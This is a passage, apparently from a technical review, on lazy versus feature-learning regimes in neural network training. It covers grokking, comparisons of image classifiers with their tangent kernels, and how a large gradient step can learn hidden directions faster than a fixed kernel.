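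Whether the sparse solution is better depends on the task. If only r of the d input coordinates matter, the L1 solution needs a number of examples proportional to r log d, while the L2 solution needs a number proportional to d. Starting with small weights is then a large advantage, but it slows early training because zero weights are a saddle point of the loss, where the gradient vanishes. For some problems with this two-layer model, s has to be exponentially small before the solution is close to the L1 limit. With three or more layers, s only has to be polynomially small, so deeper models reach the rich regime at much larger values of s.

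Width also affects the regime in Woodworth and colleagues' analysis of matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a table. Their model writes the table as a product UVᵀ, where the width n is the number of columns of U and V. The boundary between the regimes lies where the table's initial entries have a size of about 1/√n, so a wide model can be lazy even when those entries are small. They tested this by training the model on 60 entries of a 10 × 10 table with a simple hidden structure (rank one). The model recovered the structure when its initial entries were below the boundary, but above it the model fitted the 60 known entries and left the other 40 at their random starting values. This happened because two different entries in a wide factorisation have almost no similarity under the tangent kernel, so fitting one has almost no effect on another.

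### Lazy image classifiers

Chizat and colleagues applied their multiplier, α, to VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They raised α in tenfold steps from 1, the standard setting, to 10 million. Test accuracy dropped considerably and then levelled off. To check that the network had become lazy, they counted how often a ReLU neuron was active on the same images before and after training, since a nearly linearised network should keep the same activation pattern.

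A second experiment widened every layer, eightfold for VGG-11 and sevenfold for a ResNet-18, to give the lazy networks a better chance. At α = 10 million, the activation pattern was 100% stable.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |

Methods with no learned representation do better than the lazy networks. Chizat and colleagues cite 84.2% for a method using random features and 82.3% for one using features designed by hand. They conclude that lazy training is unlikely to be the reason neural networks succeed on difficult tasks.

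The training column shows that the lazy networks didn't fit the training set, even though they had far more weights than training images, so part of their deficit comes from slow optimisation. Chizat and colleagues traced the slowness to the tangent kernel of the original VGG-11. The largest 0.2% of its eigenvalues were about ten times larger than the rest, which continued to fall, so most components of the target were still unfitted when training stopped. A linearised convolutional network designed to avoid this problem had reached 77.4%. The experiment shows that standard classifiers work badly when forced into the lazy regime, but it exaggerates how much worse fixed features are than learned ones.

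It also doesn't contradict the close agreement Lee and colleagues found between a wide residual network and its linearised model. Chizat and colleagues accept that wide networks can be lazy, but they claim that the networks that perform well are far from the lazy limit.

Woodworth and colleagues avoided the optimisation problem by using an easier task. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 neurons on handwritten digits, multiplied its initial weights by different factors, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. Every network reached 100% training accuracy. The test error was about 1.4% for factors up to 2 and about 2.4% for factors of 50 or more, close to the 2.7% they got by training only the readout. This is cleaner evidence that feature learning helps. The benefit is small, as expected on a task for which random features are already good. The usual initialisation,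 with a factor of 1, was just outside the kernel regime in all their experiments. They suggest this is a good compromise, since smaller weights would be harder to train and larger ones would generalise worse.

### A run that changes regime

In these experiments, the initial scale determined the regime for the whole run. It can also determine how long a network stays lazy before it begins to learn features. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, used this delay to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues discovered grokking in networks trained on arithmetic. The small transformer that Nam and colleagues trained on arithmetic modulo 97 also showed grokking.

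Kumar and colleagues propose that the network first fits the training data with its initial features, as a kernel method would. If those features don't suit the task, this fit generalises poorly. But the training loss isn't exactly zero, and the small remaining gradients slowly change the features until the network reaches a solution that generalises. They expect grokking when the initial tangent kernel matches the task poorly, the network starts out lazy, and the training set is large enough for feature learning to succeed but too small for the kernel solution to work.

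Their main example is a network with one hidden layer whose readout weights all stay at 1:

f(x) = (α/N) [φ(w₁·x) + … + φ(w_N·x)], with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h².

The target is ½(β·x)², where β is a hidden direction in a D-dimensional input space. α controls laziness, and ε controls how well the initial kernel suits the target. Under that kernel, linear functions of the input have eigenvalue 1/D, while quadratic functions such as xᵢxⱼ have 2ε²/D². With D = 100 and ε = 1, a lazy network fits linear functions 50 times faster than quadratic ones.

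The target has no linear part, but the network first fits the training examples with a linear function because its kernel makes linear functions easy to learn, and its test loss rises above the starting value. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the neurons' weights begin to line up with β, the linear part of the output fades, and the test loss falls. Kumar and colleagues could track this exactly because the network's test loss splits into three terms: the amount of linear function left in the output, the misalignment between the weights and β, and the error in the weights' overall size.

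### Controls on the explanation

The experiments varied each of the three conditions. Raising the output scale α lengthened the delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss, and a small α removed it. Lowering ε made the network's initial features worse. This also lengthened the delay, but the final test loss was lower because the network had to learn better features. With 50 training examples the network never generalised, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 the two losses fell together.

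Kumar and colleagues also compared three runs that differed only in their labels, with the same architecture, random inputs and α. The target in each run was an eigenvector of the initial tangent kernel. The network generalised at once with the top eigenvector, grokked with the 70th and never generalised with the 100th. This is strong evidence that the initial kernel affects whether and when the network generalises.

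They then varied α in settings where other researchers had found grokking, and could shorten or remove the delay in each. These included handwritten digits, a student network imitating a teacher, and a one-layer transformer learning modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number). The transformer is the least clear case. Changing α changed its delay, so the scale matters there too, but its loss quickly departed from that of its linearised model, so the early phase was not strictly lazy even though the transformer later grokked. Kumar and colleagues therefore call the change of regime a "sufficient but not necessary" mechanism.

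*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jack Miller and colleagues that found similar delays between training and test performance in Gaussian processes and linear regression. Linear regression has no hidden features to learn, so the delay can occur without feature learning and is not by itself a sign that a network has changed regime.

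### Weight size as a rival explanation

Earlier accounts attributed grokking to the size of the weights. Ziming Liu and colleagues induced it by starting training with large weights, and argued that solutions that generalise have smaller ones. Vikrant Varma and colleagues argued that a network contains a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, and that weight decay gradually favours the generalising one because it achieves the same loss with smaller weights.

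Kumar and colleagues trained their polynomial network, and a network with 100 hidden neurons learning addition modulo 23, by plain gradient descent without weight decay. Both grokked while their weights grew, so falling weight size can't be a general cause of grokking. They attribute Liu and colleagues' result to large initial weights making a network lazy. To test this, they kept the large weights but reduced α, which made the grokking disappear.

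Weight decay still affects the timing, because it shrinks all the weights and so keeps changing the tangent kernel. Kumar and colleagues showed that output scale can offset this effect in the modular addition transformer. With α = 0.5 and a weight decay of 1, the transformer generalised after a long delay. Raising the weight decay to 5 removed the delay, and then raising α to 1.4 brought it back. Weight size alone does not easily explain why changing the output scale would undo the effect of stronger weight decay.

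Later work combines the two ideas. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase that ends near the lazy solution, then a slow drift towards the rich one through solutions that also fit the training data. Weight decay can start or speed up this drift. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), it is still unclear what causal role weight size plays, although it has been widely observed to correlate with grokking. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified linear networks, treats grokking as the result of a poor initialisation and recommends starting in the rich regime, for instance with smaller initial weights or larger targets. This advice doesn't depend on whether weight size causes grokking.

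### The geometry of the two solutions

Cullen and colleagues ask why a network that already fits its training data would move to a different solution. They use singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many weight settings compute the same function. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient λ. Near a given solution, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within a small amount δ of the minimum shrinks roughly as δ^λ. For two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², that volume is a disc whose area is proportional to δ, so λ = 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight doesn't affect it, so the volume is a strip whose area is proportional to √δ, and λ = ½. At δ = 0.0001, the strip is about a hundred times larger than the disc.

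A Bayesian learner with m training examples prefers solutions with a lower value of mL + λ log m, where L is the average loss. If two solutions fit equally well, it prefers the one with the smaller λ. Cullen and colleagues suggest that grokking is a move from a memorising solution with a large λ to a generalising one with a smaller λ, and that the noise in stochastic gradient descent favours this move.

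They derived formulas for λ in networks with one hidden layer of K neurons and squaring as the nonlinear function, trained on addition modulo p. The lazy solution has a λ between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, and the generic feature-learning solution has a λ of K(3p − 1)/2. In their main experiment, p = 53 and K = 1,024, so λ is at most 27,136 for the lazy solution and is 80,896 for the feature-learning one. The explanation needs the feature-learning solution to have the lower λ. The two values aren't directly comparable, because the lazy formula counts only the readout weights as adjustable, and the feature-learning formula overestimates λ if many neurons end up redundant. But the formulas alone don't show that the generalising solution is simpler.

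The measurements support the idea better. Over 100 runs with different random starts, the estimated λ rose to a peak and then declined while accuracy on new examples rose sharply and training accuracy stayed the same throughout. The estimate uses only training data, so it could signal generalisation without a test set. A standard measure of the loss's curvature also rose and fell during grokking, but it rose again afterwards while λ continued to fall. Cullen and colleagues note that their theory covers which solution a Bayesian learner prefers, not the path of gradient descent. They also describe the early solution as lazy and the late one as feature learning. Their account therefore adds a possible reason for the change of regime, but does not replace Kumar and colleagues' variables as the explanation for its timing.

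### Grokking in kernel machines

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, produced grokking without a neural network or gradient descent. Their procedure, the Recursive Feature Machine, adds feature learning to an ordinary kernel method by repeating three steps:

1. Fit the training data exactly with kernel regression.
2. Measure which directions in the input space affect the fitted function most. The measure is the average gradient outer product: take the gradient of the output with respect to the input at each training example, multiply it by its own transpose, and average the resulting matrices.
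3. Use a power of this matrix to stretch the inputs along the important directions, then return to the first step.

Within one round, the features are fixed and the method is a pure kernel machine. Between rounds, the kernel changes to reflect the data.

On arithmetic modulo 61, the training loss was zero in every round. Test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss stayed constant for about eight rounds, then accuracy rose quickly to 100%. But the matrix had been changing from the start. For addition and subtraction, it developed blocks whose entries are constant along each diagonal, and its distance from a perfect version of this pattern shrank almost linearly over the first ten rounds. Such blocks let a kernel machine do modular arithmetic with Fourier transforms.

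To isolate the effect of the features, Mallinar and colleagues ran a control experiment. They transformed the inputs with randomly generated blocks that had the striped pattern, then trained a standard kernel machine once, with no feature updates. This machine did better than the full procedure, so a fixed kernel can learn modular addition given the right features. The result fits Kumar and colleagues' claim that the match between kernel and task determines whether a lazy learner generalises.

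In the theory behind the experiment, Mallinar and colleagues proved only that a kernel machine with suitable striped matrices, one for each possible answer, carries out the Fourier method when it trains on all possible examples. They did not prove that the procedure finds such matrices from part of the data, although *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes the theorem that way.

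Mallinar and colleagues also trained neural networks with one hidden layer on the same tasks, and the first-layer weights developed the same stripes. Transforming the inputs with random striped matrices before training largely removed the delay. When trained on 17.5% of the possible examples, networks given the transformed inputs reached perfect test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while networks given ordinary inputs had not reached it after 3,000.

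These results count heavily against explanations that rely on weight decay or a particular optimiser, since the kernel machine has neither. They are less of a problem for Kumar and colleagues, because the procedure fits the data before it updates any features, as their account requires. But they do mean that feature learning may begin well before the sudden rise in accuracy, which marks the point at which the features become good enough to use. In ordinary runs of the neural networks, too, the striped pattern improved for 5 to 10 epochs while the test loss did not.

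## Image classifiers compared with their own kernels

If an ordinary image classifier worked as a kernel method, its own tangent kernel would classify new images about as well as the network does. From 2019, researchers tested this without deliberately pushing the networks into the lazy regime. Most used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels. The kernels were more accurate than the networks in some comparisons, but less accurate for the architectures that classify images best, and their errors fell more slowly as the training set grew.

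### The exact kernel of a convolutional network

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, gave the first efficient algorithm for computing a convolutional network's infinite-width NTK exactly. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so the kernel for two images compares patches of one with patches of the other. A rule similar to the one for fully connected networks updates these comparisons layer by layer. Two CIFAR-10 images have about a million pairs of positions to compare.

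The last step depends on the network's readout. A flattened network has separate readout weights for each position, so its kernel adds up only comparisons between patches at the same position. A pooled network averages each channel over the whole image before the readout, so its kernel adds up comparisons between patches at all pairs of positions. An object in one image can therefore match a similar object elsewhere in the other.

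Arora and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 channels on all of CIFAR-10, using squared loss and no data augmentation, batch normalisation or weight decay. They compared the test accuracies with those of the exact kernels.

| Layers | Flattened network | Flattened kernel | Pooled network | Pooled kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
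| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The best kernel scored 77.4%, about ten percentage points better than any earlier fixed kernel derived from an infinitely wide network. The kernels beat the three-layer networks, but from four layers on, the pooled networks led by five to seven points. The flattened networks improved a lot with depth while their kernels hardly improved, so the networks led by 11 points at 21 layers. Arora and colleagues concluded that finite width has benefits that theories of the kernel regime probably can't fully explain.

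These networks were wide, but their training did not follow the kernel limit closely. The researchers multiplied the output by 0.05 to keep it small at the start of training, and their proof that the network and kernel agree requires a wider network as this multiplier shrinks. They also used the best of three learning rates for each network instead of a very small one.

### Which networks lose to their kernels

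In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) separated the effects of these choices. Their fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 neurons, and their convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels. They trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, starting with conditions that favour kernel behaviour: a small constant learning rate, squared loss and no weight decay. They then added common training practices. The accuracies below are for the NTK parametrisation, and "tuned" means with weight decay, a larger learning rate and early stopping.

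| Architecture | One network | 64 networks averaged | One tuned network | NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2% | 58.1% | 55.4% | 58.3% |
| Convolutional, flattened | 60.7% | 71.3% | 77.5% | 66.8% |
| Convolutional, pooled | 80.6% | 85.2% | 82.4% | 77.0% |

The kernel describes the fully connected networks well. A single network is less accurate than its kernel, mainly because its random starting weights leave some noise in its predictions. Averaging the predictions of 64 networks removes most of that noise and raises the accuracy to the kernel's level. A single pooled network already beats its kernel, and averaging increases the lead, so noise can't explain the difference.

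The flattened networks gained most from tuning, and Lee and colleagues found a likely reason. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so its activations shift when the image does. A flattened network could use this property to recognise shifted objects, but the property has no effect on the output in the infinite-width limit. When the researchers shifted the test images, a wide flattened network lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected one. A narrower network with 128 channels and weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly. Sharing filters across positions therefore seems to help a flattened network only when it is far from the kernel regime.

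Exact kernel regression is also a fairer test of fixed features than training a linearised network, because it avoids slow optimisation. The linearised pooled network had a training accuracy below 90% even after more than 10 million steps, and a test accuracy of only about 70%. Slow optimisation also limited the lazy classifiers of Chizat and colleagues. Pooled networks still outperform exact kernel regression.

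### Better kernels and larger datasets

These first comparisons understated what kernels can do. Lee and colleagues raised the pooled NTK's accuracy from 77.0% to 83.2% by applying ZCA whitening, a preprocessing step that removes correlations between pixels, and tuning its strength. Single pooled networks trained on whitened images reached 83.8% to 84.9%.

Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, is harder to use with kernels because the computation needed for exact regression grows with the cube of the number of examples. To limit this computation, Lee and colleagues fitted a separate kernel predictor to each of 32 randomly augmented versions of the training set and averaged the predictions. This gave 84.8% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for a tuned pooled network with augmentation.

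That 84.8% came from the Gaussian-process kernel, which corresponds to training only the readout. This kernel usually did better than the NTK. So training the lower layers often brought no benefit in the infinite-width limit, which is hard to reconcile with their importance in practical networks.

Kernels are also competitive when data is scarce. In a follow-up study that several of Arora's co-workers joined, convolutional kernels trained on 10 to 640 CIFAR-10 images beat a ResNet-34 classifier by one to three percentage points.

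In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) removed much of the limit on dataset size by spreading the computation over many machines. They solved the regression step by step with conjugate gradients, a method that only needs to multiply the kernel table by vectors. For five million examples, that table was about 100 terabytes. Their best kernel came from a ten-layer pooled network called Myrtle. It reached 91.2% accuracy with 20 augmented versions of the CIFAR-10 training set, a total of one million images.

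A finite Myrtle network trained with augmentation had reached 96.0%, so the kernel still made more than twice as many errors. The accuracy gap was wider on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with the same classes, where the kernel scored 79.4% and the network 89.8%. However, when Adlam and colleagues trained a Myrtle kernel on 1.6 million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, it scored 89.1% on the real test set. A ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained on the same synthetic collection scored 89.0%.

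The kernels also did well outside image classification. When predicting how mutations affect a viral protein, with between 82,000 and 284,000 examples, they beat the best previously reported method on three of six data splits. On a benchmark of about 400,000 small molecules, a kernel derived from a simple graph network had an average precision of 0.265. Comparable finite networks had 0.202 and 0.227, and the best method at the time had 0.301. A fixed kernel can therefore be a good practical choice for some scientific datasets, even though it explains the best image classifiers poorly.

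### Kernels that learn representations

The highest reported accuracy for a kernel method on CIFAR-10 is 94.5%, from *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines* (Milsom, Anson and Aitchison, 2024). The paper puts standard ResNets at around 95% and still cites 91.2% as the benchmark for traditional infinite-width networks. Its method has no neurons or weights in the usual sense, but the kernel is not fixed.

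In an ordinary infinitely wide network, a formula computes each layer's table of similarities between inputs from the previous layer's table. A deep kernel machine instead treats these tables as adjustable parameters. Its training objective rewards a good fit to the labels and penalises tables that differ from what the formula would give. *Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines* (Milsom, Anson and Aitchison, 2023) described the first convolutional version, which reached 92.7% accuracy. The later version adds random noise to the tables during training to reduce overfitting, and uses faster, lower-precision arithmetic so that training can run for longer.

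This result supports the idea that classifying images well requires learned representations but not a neural network. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the 91.2% and 94.5% models also differ in architecture and training procedure. Kernels also still take far more GPU time to train than neural networks. The 92.7% model took about 77 GPU hours, while *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) describes a network that reaches 94% in 3.29 seconds.

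### How quickly error falls with more data

A comparison at one dataset size can mislead, because the method that does better with 500 images may do worse with 500,000. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran therefore measured how quickly test error falls as the number of training examples m increases (*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, 2022). For many networks the error is roughly proportional to m^(−β), so a larger exponent β means the error falls faster.

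The main task was telling dogs from horses in synthetic images like those of CIFAR-10. The experiments compared three models trained with the same optimiser settings: a Myrtle network with 64 channels in its first layer, its empirical NTK at initialisation, and its infinite-width NTK. All the experiments used the NTK parametrisation, in which the three models would become identical at infinite width.

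| Model | Exponent β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | about 10 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | about 26 times |
| Empirical NTK at initialisation | 0.185 | about 42 times |

The network's advantage therefore grows with the dataset, which is consistent with kernels doing well on small ones. The advantage also held when Vyas and colleagues changed the optimisation. The network's exponent was 0.333 with a learning rate three times higher and 0.262 with one ten times lower, and it stayed above the kernels' exponents without momentum or early stopping. These results cover two-class tasks on two image collections, and the researchers don't claim that the gap exists for every dataset. For some artificial targets, kernels provably need far more examples than networks do.

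Networks with 16 and 1,024 channels had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279, so even the wide one was far from the kernel limit. With 4,000 training images, widening the network first reduced its test error, then raised it towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The increase was clearer on a task with 1,000 images of house numbers, where the researchers could test up to 4,096 channels. In this parametrisation, test error rises because extra width eventually prevents the network from learning features.

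A kernel can still be informative about a network that outperforms it. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) reports that a task's alignment with the empirical NTK at initialisation is a good guide to its relative difficulty for a deep network. The initial kernel seems to rank tasks by difficulty better than it predicts a network's final performance on them.

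### Kernels taken after some training

All of these fixed kernels come from random weights. One can also stop a network partway through training and use the gradients at its current weights as the features of a new kernel. Unlike the initial kernel, this one contains information from the labels, because the labels influenced the weights. Researchers have also built kernels this way from pretrained language models.

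Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs. At different points in training, they replaced the network with its linearisation around the current weights and trained only that from then on. A model linearised after three or four epochs had at most a third of the test error of one linearised at initialisation. When they waited until somewhere between epochs 30 and 90, the linearised model essentially matched the full network's final accuracy.

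Most of the useful change in the kernel therefore happened in the first half of training, and a linear fit could replace the rest of training. But this doesn't support the original kernel explanation, because training produced the later kernel, and the theory of infinitely wide networks doesn't explain how that kernel's features arose.

Large learning rates only partly explain why the initial kernel failed. Fort and colleagues also continued training the real network at a very low learning rate, at which a very wide network would match its linearised model. During the first few epochs, the real network still reached a lower error than the linearised one. After that, the two gave nearly the same result.

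The linearised model in these experiments starts with the outputs the network has already learned, which could explain some of its success. Vyas and colleagues removed this advantage by keeping only the gradient features and fitting them from scratch. When they took the kernel at the end of training on a given number of images and fitted it to the same images, it performed about as well as the network. The result was similar with an equal number of new images, so the kernel's learned features were useful beyond the images used to train the network.

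These features also depended on how much data the network was trained on. Vyas and colleagues trained networks on up to about a million images, then fitted each resulting kernel to only 500. The kernel's accuracy kept improving as the network's training set grew. When they fitted kernels from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images to increasing amounts of data, the exponents were only 0.103 and 0.097. No single trained kernel could reproduce the network's improvement with data, because the network learns better features as it gets more examples.

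### Does the kernel settle down?

Fort and colleagues measured how fast the kernel changes, using the angle between kernels at nearby times. The speed was high at first, then dropped within a few epochs to a low but non-zero value. The same pattern appeared with a constant learning rate, so scheduled reductions in the rate didn't cause it.

The researchers also copied a network at different points in training and continued training the copies with different random batches of images. Copies made at the very start ended in separate low-loss regions, with a barrier of higher error on the straight line between them. The barrier had almost disappeared for copies made after two or three epochs, which is also when the change in speed occurred. The early, fast-changing period therefore largely determined the region in which the network would finish.

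Vyas and colleagues disputed that the kernel's improvement slows abruptly. They plotted the kernel's test error against training time on logarithmic axes. The kernel stayed almost constant for the first 140 batches, about half an epoch, and then improved along a nearly straight line until the network's training error fell below 5%, at epoch 32. A quantity that halves with each tenfold increase in training time follows such a line, but on ordinary axes it seems to drop quickly and then flatten.

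The two sets of measurements are compatible because Fort and colleagues measured how far the kernel moves per epoch, while Vyas and colleagues measured how useful it is. A kernel that moves more slowly can still improve by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in training time. The disappearing barrier is better evidence of a distinct early phase than the shape of the curve on linear axes.

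More recent work supports an early transition but not a fully lazy second phase. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs. They ran pairs of networks with identical starting weights and batches, and at some point during training made a change of size 10⁻⁷ to the weights of one. An early change made the two networks diverge until they gave different answers on many test images, while a late one had little effect. The transition came at around step 2,500 for VGG-16 and between steps 100 and 500 for ResNet-20. The tangent kernel became more stable at about the same time.

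After the transition, the kernel kept changing but stayed within a narrow range of angles around its earlier position, which Zhou and colleagues call the cone effect. Their earlier workshop paper, *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025), reports that this limited change improves performance, since networks that continue normal training in the second phase do significantly better than ones that switch to purely lazy training. This agrees with Fort and colleagues' finding that linearising a network after only a few epochs still lowers its accuracy. The workshop paper also includes a counterexample to the two-phase pattern.

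## Learning a function that depends on a few hidden directions

Trained image classifiers learn features that save data, but nobody can write those features down, so it is hard to say where the saving comes from. Theorists therefore study targets with a useful feature that they have chosen themselves. A single-index target depends on its input only through one unknown direction:

f*(x) = g(u·x),

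where x has d coordinates, u is a vector of length 1, and g is an ordinary function of one variable. A multi-index target depends on r such directions, with r much smaller than d. Simon and colleagues count multi-index models among the solvable settings of deep learning theory. A sparse parity is a similar target for inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. Its output is the product of k of the coordinates, for example x₃x₁₇x₈₀, and the learner doesn't know which ones. Anyone who knew the relevant directions or coordinates could ignore the rest of the input and would have an easy problem.

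### Why a fixed kernel needs so many examples

For inputs of equal length, the NTK of an infinitely wide, fully connected network depends only on the angle between them. Rotating every input in the same way therefore leaves the kernel unchanged, so it can't give u more weight than any other direction.

For parities, it is easy to count the examples a kernel method needs. Different parities are uncorrelated, and a kernel method trained on m examples can reliably learn at most m of them. If there are M parities of a given size, it can therefore explain at most a fraction m/M of their variance on average. Parities of the same size are equally hard for the kernel, so its expected performance on the target parity is no better than this average. For d = 100, the numbers are as follows.

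| Coordinates multiplied, k | Number of parities | Fewest examples to explain half the variance | dᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 2,475 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 80,850 | 1,000,000 |

The number of parities is close to dᵏ/k!, so for fixed k the requirement grows as dᵏ. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, proved a bound of this kind on the average error of every method that fits a linear combination of fixed features.

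The same growth appears for targets on continuous inputs. Such a target can be split into components by degree. The linear component is the best linear fit, the quadratic component is what a quadratic function can add to that fit, and so on. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) gives the test error of kernel regression for large d. If the inputs are spread nearly evenly over all directions and m lies well between dˡ and dˡ⁺¹, the kernel learns the components up to degree l and none of the higher ones. The theorem assumes a smooth kernel that depends only on the inner product of the inputs and has a positive coefficient for each degree up to l. With d = 100, it suggests that a kernel learns only the linear component from 1,000 examples, and also learns the quadratic component from 100,000.

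A single neuron, f*(x) = φ(u·x), can have polynomial components of every degree. Ghorbani and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the kernel's error on such a target stays above a fixed level if the number of examples grows only polynomially in d. A network with one trained neuron can learn such a target from about d log d examples.

### One large gradient step

A network can do better by moving its first-layer weights towards u. Consider a network with one hidden layer,

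f(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + aₙφ(wₙ·x),

whose output is close to zero at the start. With squared loss, the first step of gradient descent adds to each wᵢ the vector

η aᵢ (1/m) Σⱼ yⱼ φ′(wᵢ·xⱼ) xⱼ.

The neurons differ here in two ways, through their readout weight aᵢ and through the slope φ′(wᵢ·xⱼ). If we replace the slope by its average value c, the update becomes

η c aᵢ v, with v = (1/m) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ.

Every neuron now moves along the same vector v, by an amount that depends only on its readout weight. The update to the weight matrix therefore has rank one. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) proved in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* that the relative error of this rank-one approximation shrinks as 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors.

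The vector v points roughly towards u. For Gaussian inputs, the part of x perpendicular to u is independent of the label, so it averages out and leaves μu, where μ is the slope of the best linear fit to g. With m examples, v also has a random part of length about √(d/m), if the labels have variance 1. Suppose d = 100 and the linear component accounts for half the variance of the labels, so μ² = 0.5. The cosine of the angle between v and u is then about 0.58 with 100 examples, 0.91 with 1,000 and 0.99 with 10,000, compared with about 0.1 for a neuron at random initialization.

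After a large step, the input to neuron i is approximately its old random input plus sᵢ(u·x), where sᵢ varies between neurons because their readout weights differ. Each neuron's output is then a different curve in the single variable u·x, blurred by the old random input. The readout only has to combine these curves to match g, which is a one-dimensional problem.

### How large the step has to be

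Ba and colleagues compared two learning rates in a limit where the number of examples, the input dimension and the width all grow in proportion. Their theorems assume Gaussian inputs, and that both the single-index target and the nonlinear function φ have a non-zero linear component. The initial output is small, as under μP. They fit the readout by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) on fresh examples, independent of those used for the gradient step.

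At the smaller learning rate, the step moves each neuron's weight vector by about 1/√n of its length, or 1% at a width of 10,000. The step improves on the initial random features because all the neurons move in the same direction. But the fitted network still can't beat the best linear function of the input. Ba and colleagues proved that this remains true after any fixed number of such steps if φ is odd. The initial kernels, including the NTK, have the same limitation when m is proportional to d.

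At a learning rate √n times larger, each neuron moves by an amount comparable to its length, and its activation changes by a similar proportion. This is the scaling of μP. The test error is then at most

10τ + C[√(τd/m) + d/m],

where C is a constant and τ measures how well an average of blurred neurons can reproduce g. If g and φ are both the error function, an S-shaped curve, then τ is zero and the test error falls in proportion to d/m. A kernel would be left with the entire nonlinear part of the target as error. If both are tanh, the trained network also beats the kernel when m/d is large enough. For other pairs τ may be too large for the theorem to guarantee any advantage, and Ba and colleagues expect that learning a good representation generally takes more than one step.

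The learning rate matters in ordinary training too. Wang, Engel and colleagues, in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, trained a network of width 1,500 on 2,000 examples with 1,000 input coordinates. The target was a smoothed ReLU of one direction plus a small term in the length of the input. The linearised model had a test error of 0.319. Stochastic gradient descent reached 0.369 with a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.238 with a learning rate of 22. With the larger rate, but not the smaller, one large eigenvalue separated from the rest of the kernel's spectrum, and its eigenvector was aligned with the target. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, had the lowest error, 0.211. These networks used the NTK parametrisation, the scaling that makes infinitely wide networks lazy, so a large learning rate can take a finite network out of the kernel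 regime even under that scaling.

### From an easy component to a difficult one

Ba and colleagues' step finds u through the linear component of the target. In *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) removed that component by subtracting the best linear fit from the labels. They showed that u can also be found through the quadratic component, though this requires more data.

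For a ReLU network, the first update to a neuron with weights w is then approximately proportional to Hw, where H is the matrix of the target's second derivatives, averaged over inputs. For a single-index target, Hw is a multiple of (u·w)u, so the update again points along u, but its size now depends on u·w, the neuron's initial overlap with u. That overlap is about 1/√d, or 0.1 for d = 100. The random part of the gradient still has size √(d/m), so the part along u is clearly larger only if m is well above d², or 10,000.

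Their main theorem covers polynomials of degree p that depend on r directions. It assumes Gaussian inputs, an input dimension well above r^(3/2), and a matrix H of rank r, which means that every relevant direction shows up in the quadratic component. Training consists of one large step on the first layer, with weight decay that exactly cancels the initial weights, followed by training of the readout alone on the same examples. A number of examples of order

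d²r + drᵖ

is enough, compared with dᵖ for a kernel. For a polynomial of degree 4 in one direction out of 100, that is about 10,000 examples instead of 100 million, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The degree p no longer appears as a power of d, because the network learns the high-degree components after it has found the direction.

Damian and colleagues tested this with d = 10 and a target with quadratic and degree-4 components of equal variance. A network of width 100 learned both components. Random features and the NTK learned only the quadratic one, which left half the variance unexplained. The network's error fell almost to zero without levelling off at one half, as expected if finding the direction is hard and fitting the curve is easy.

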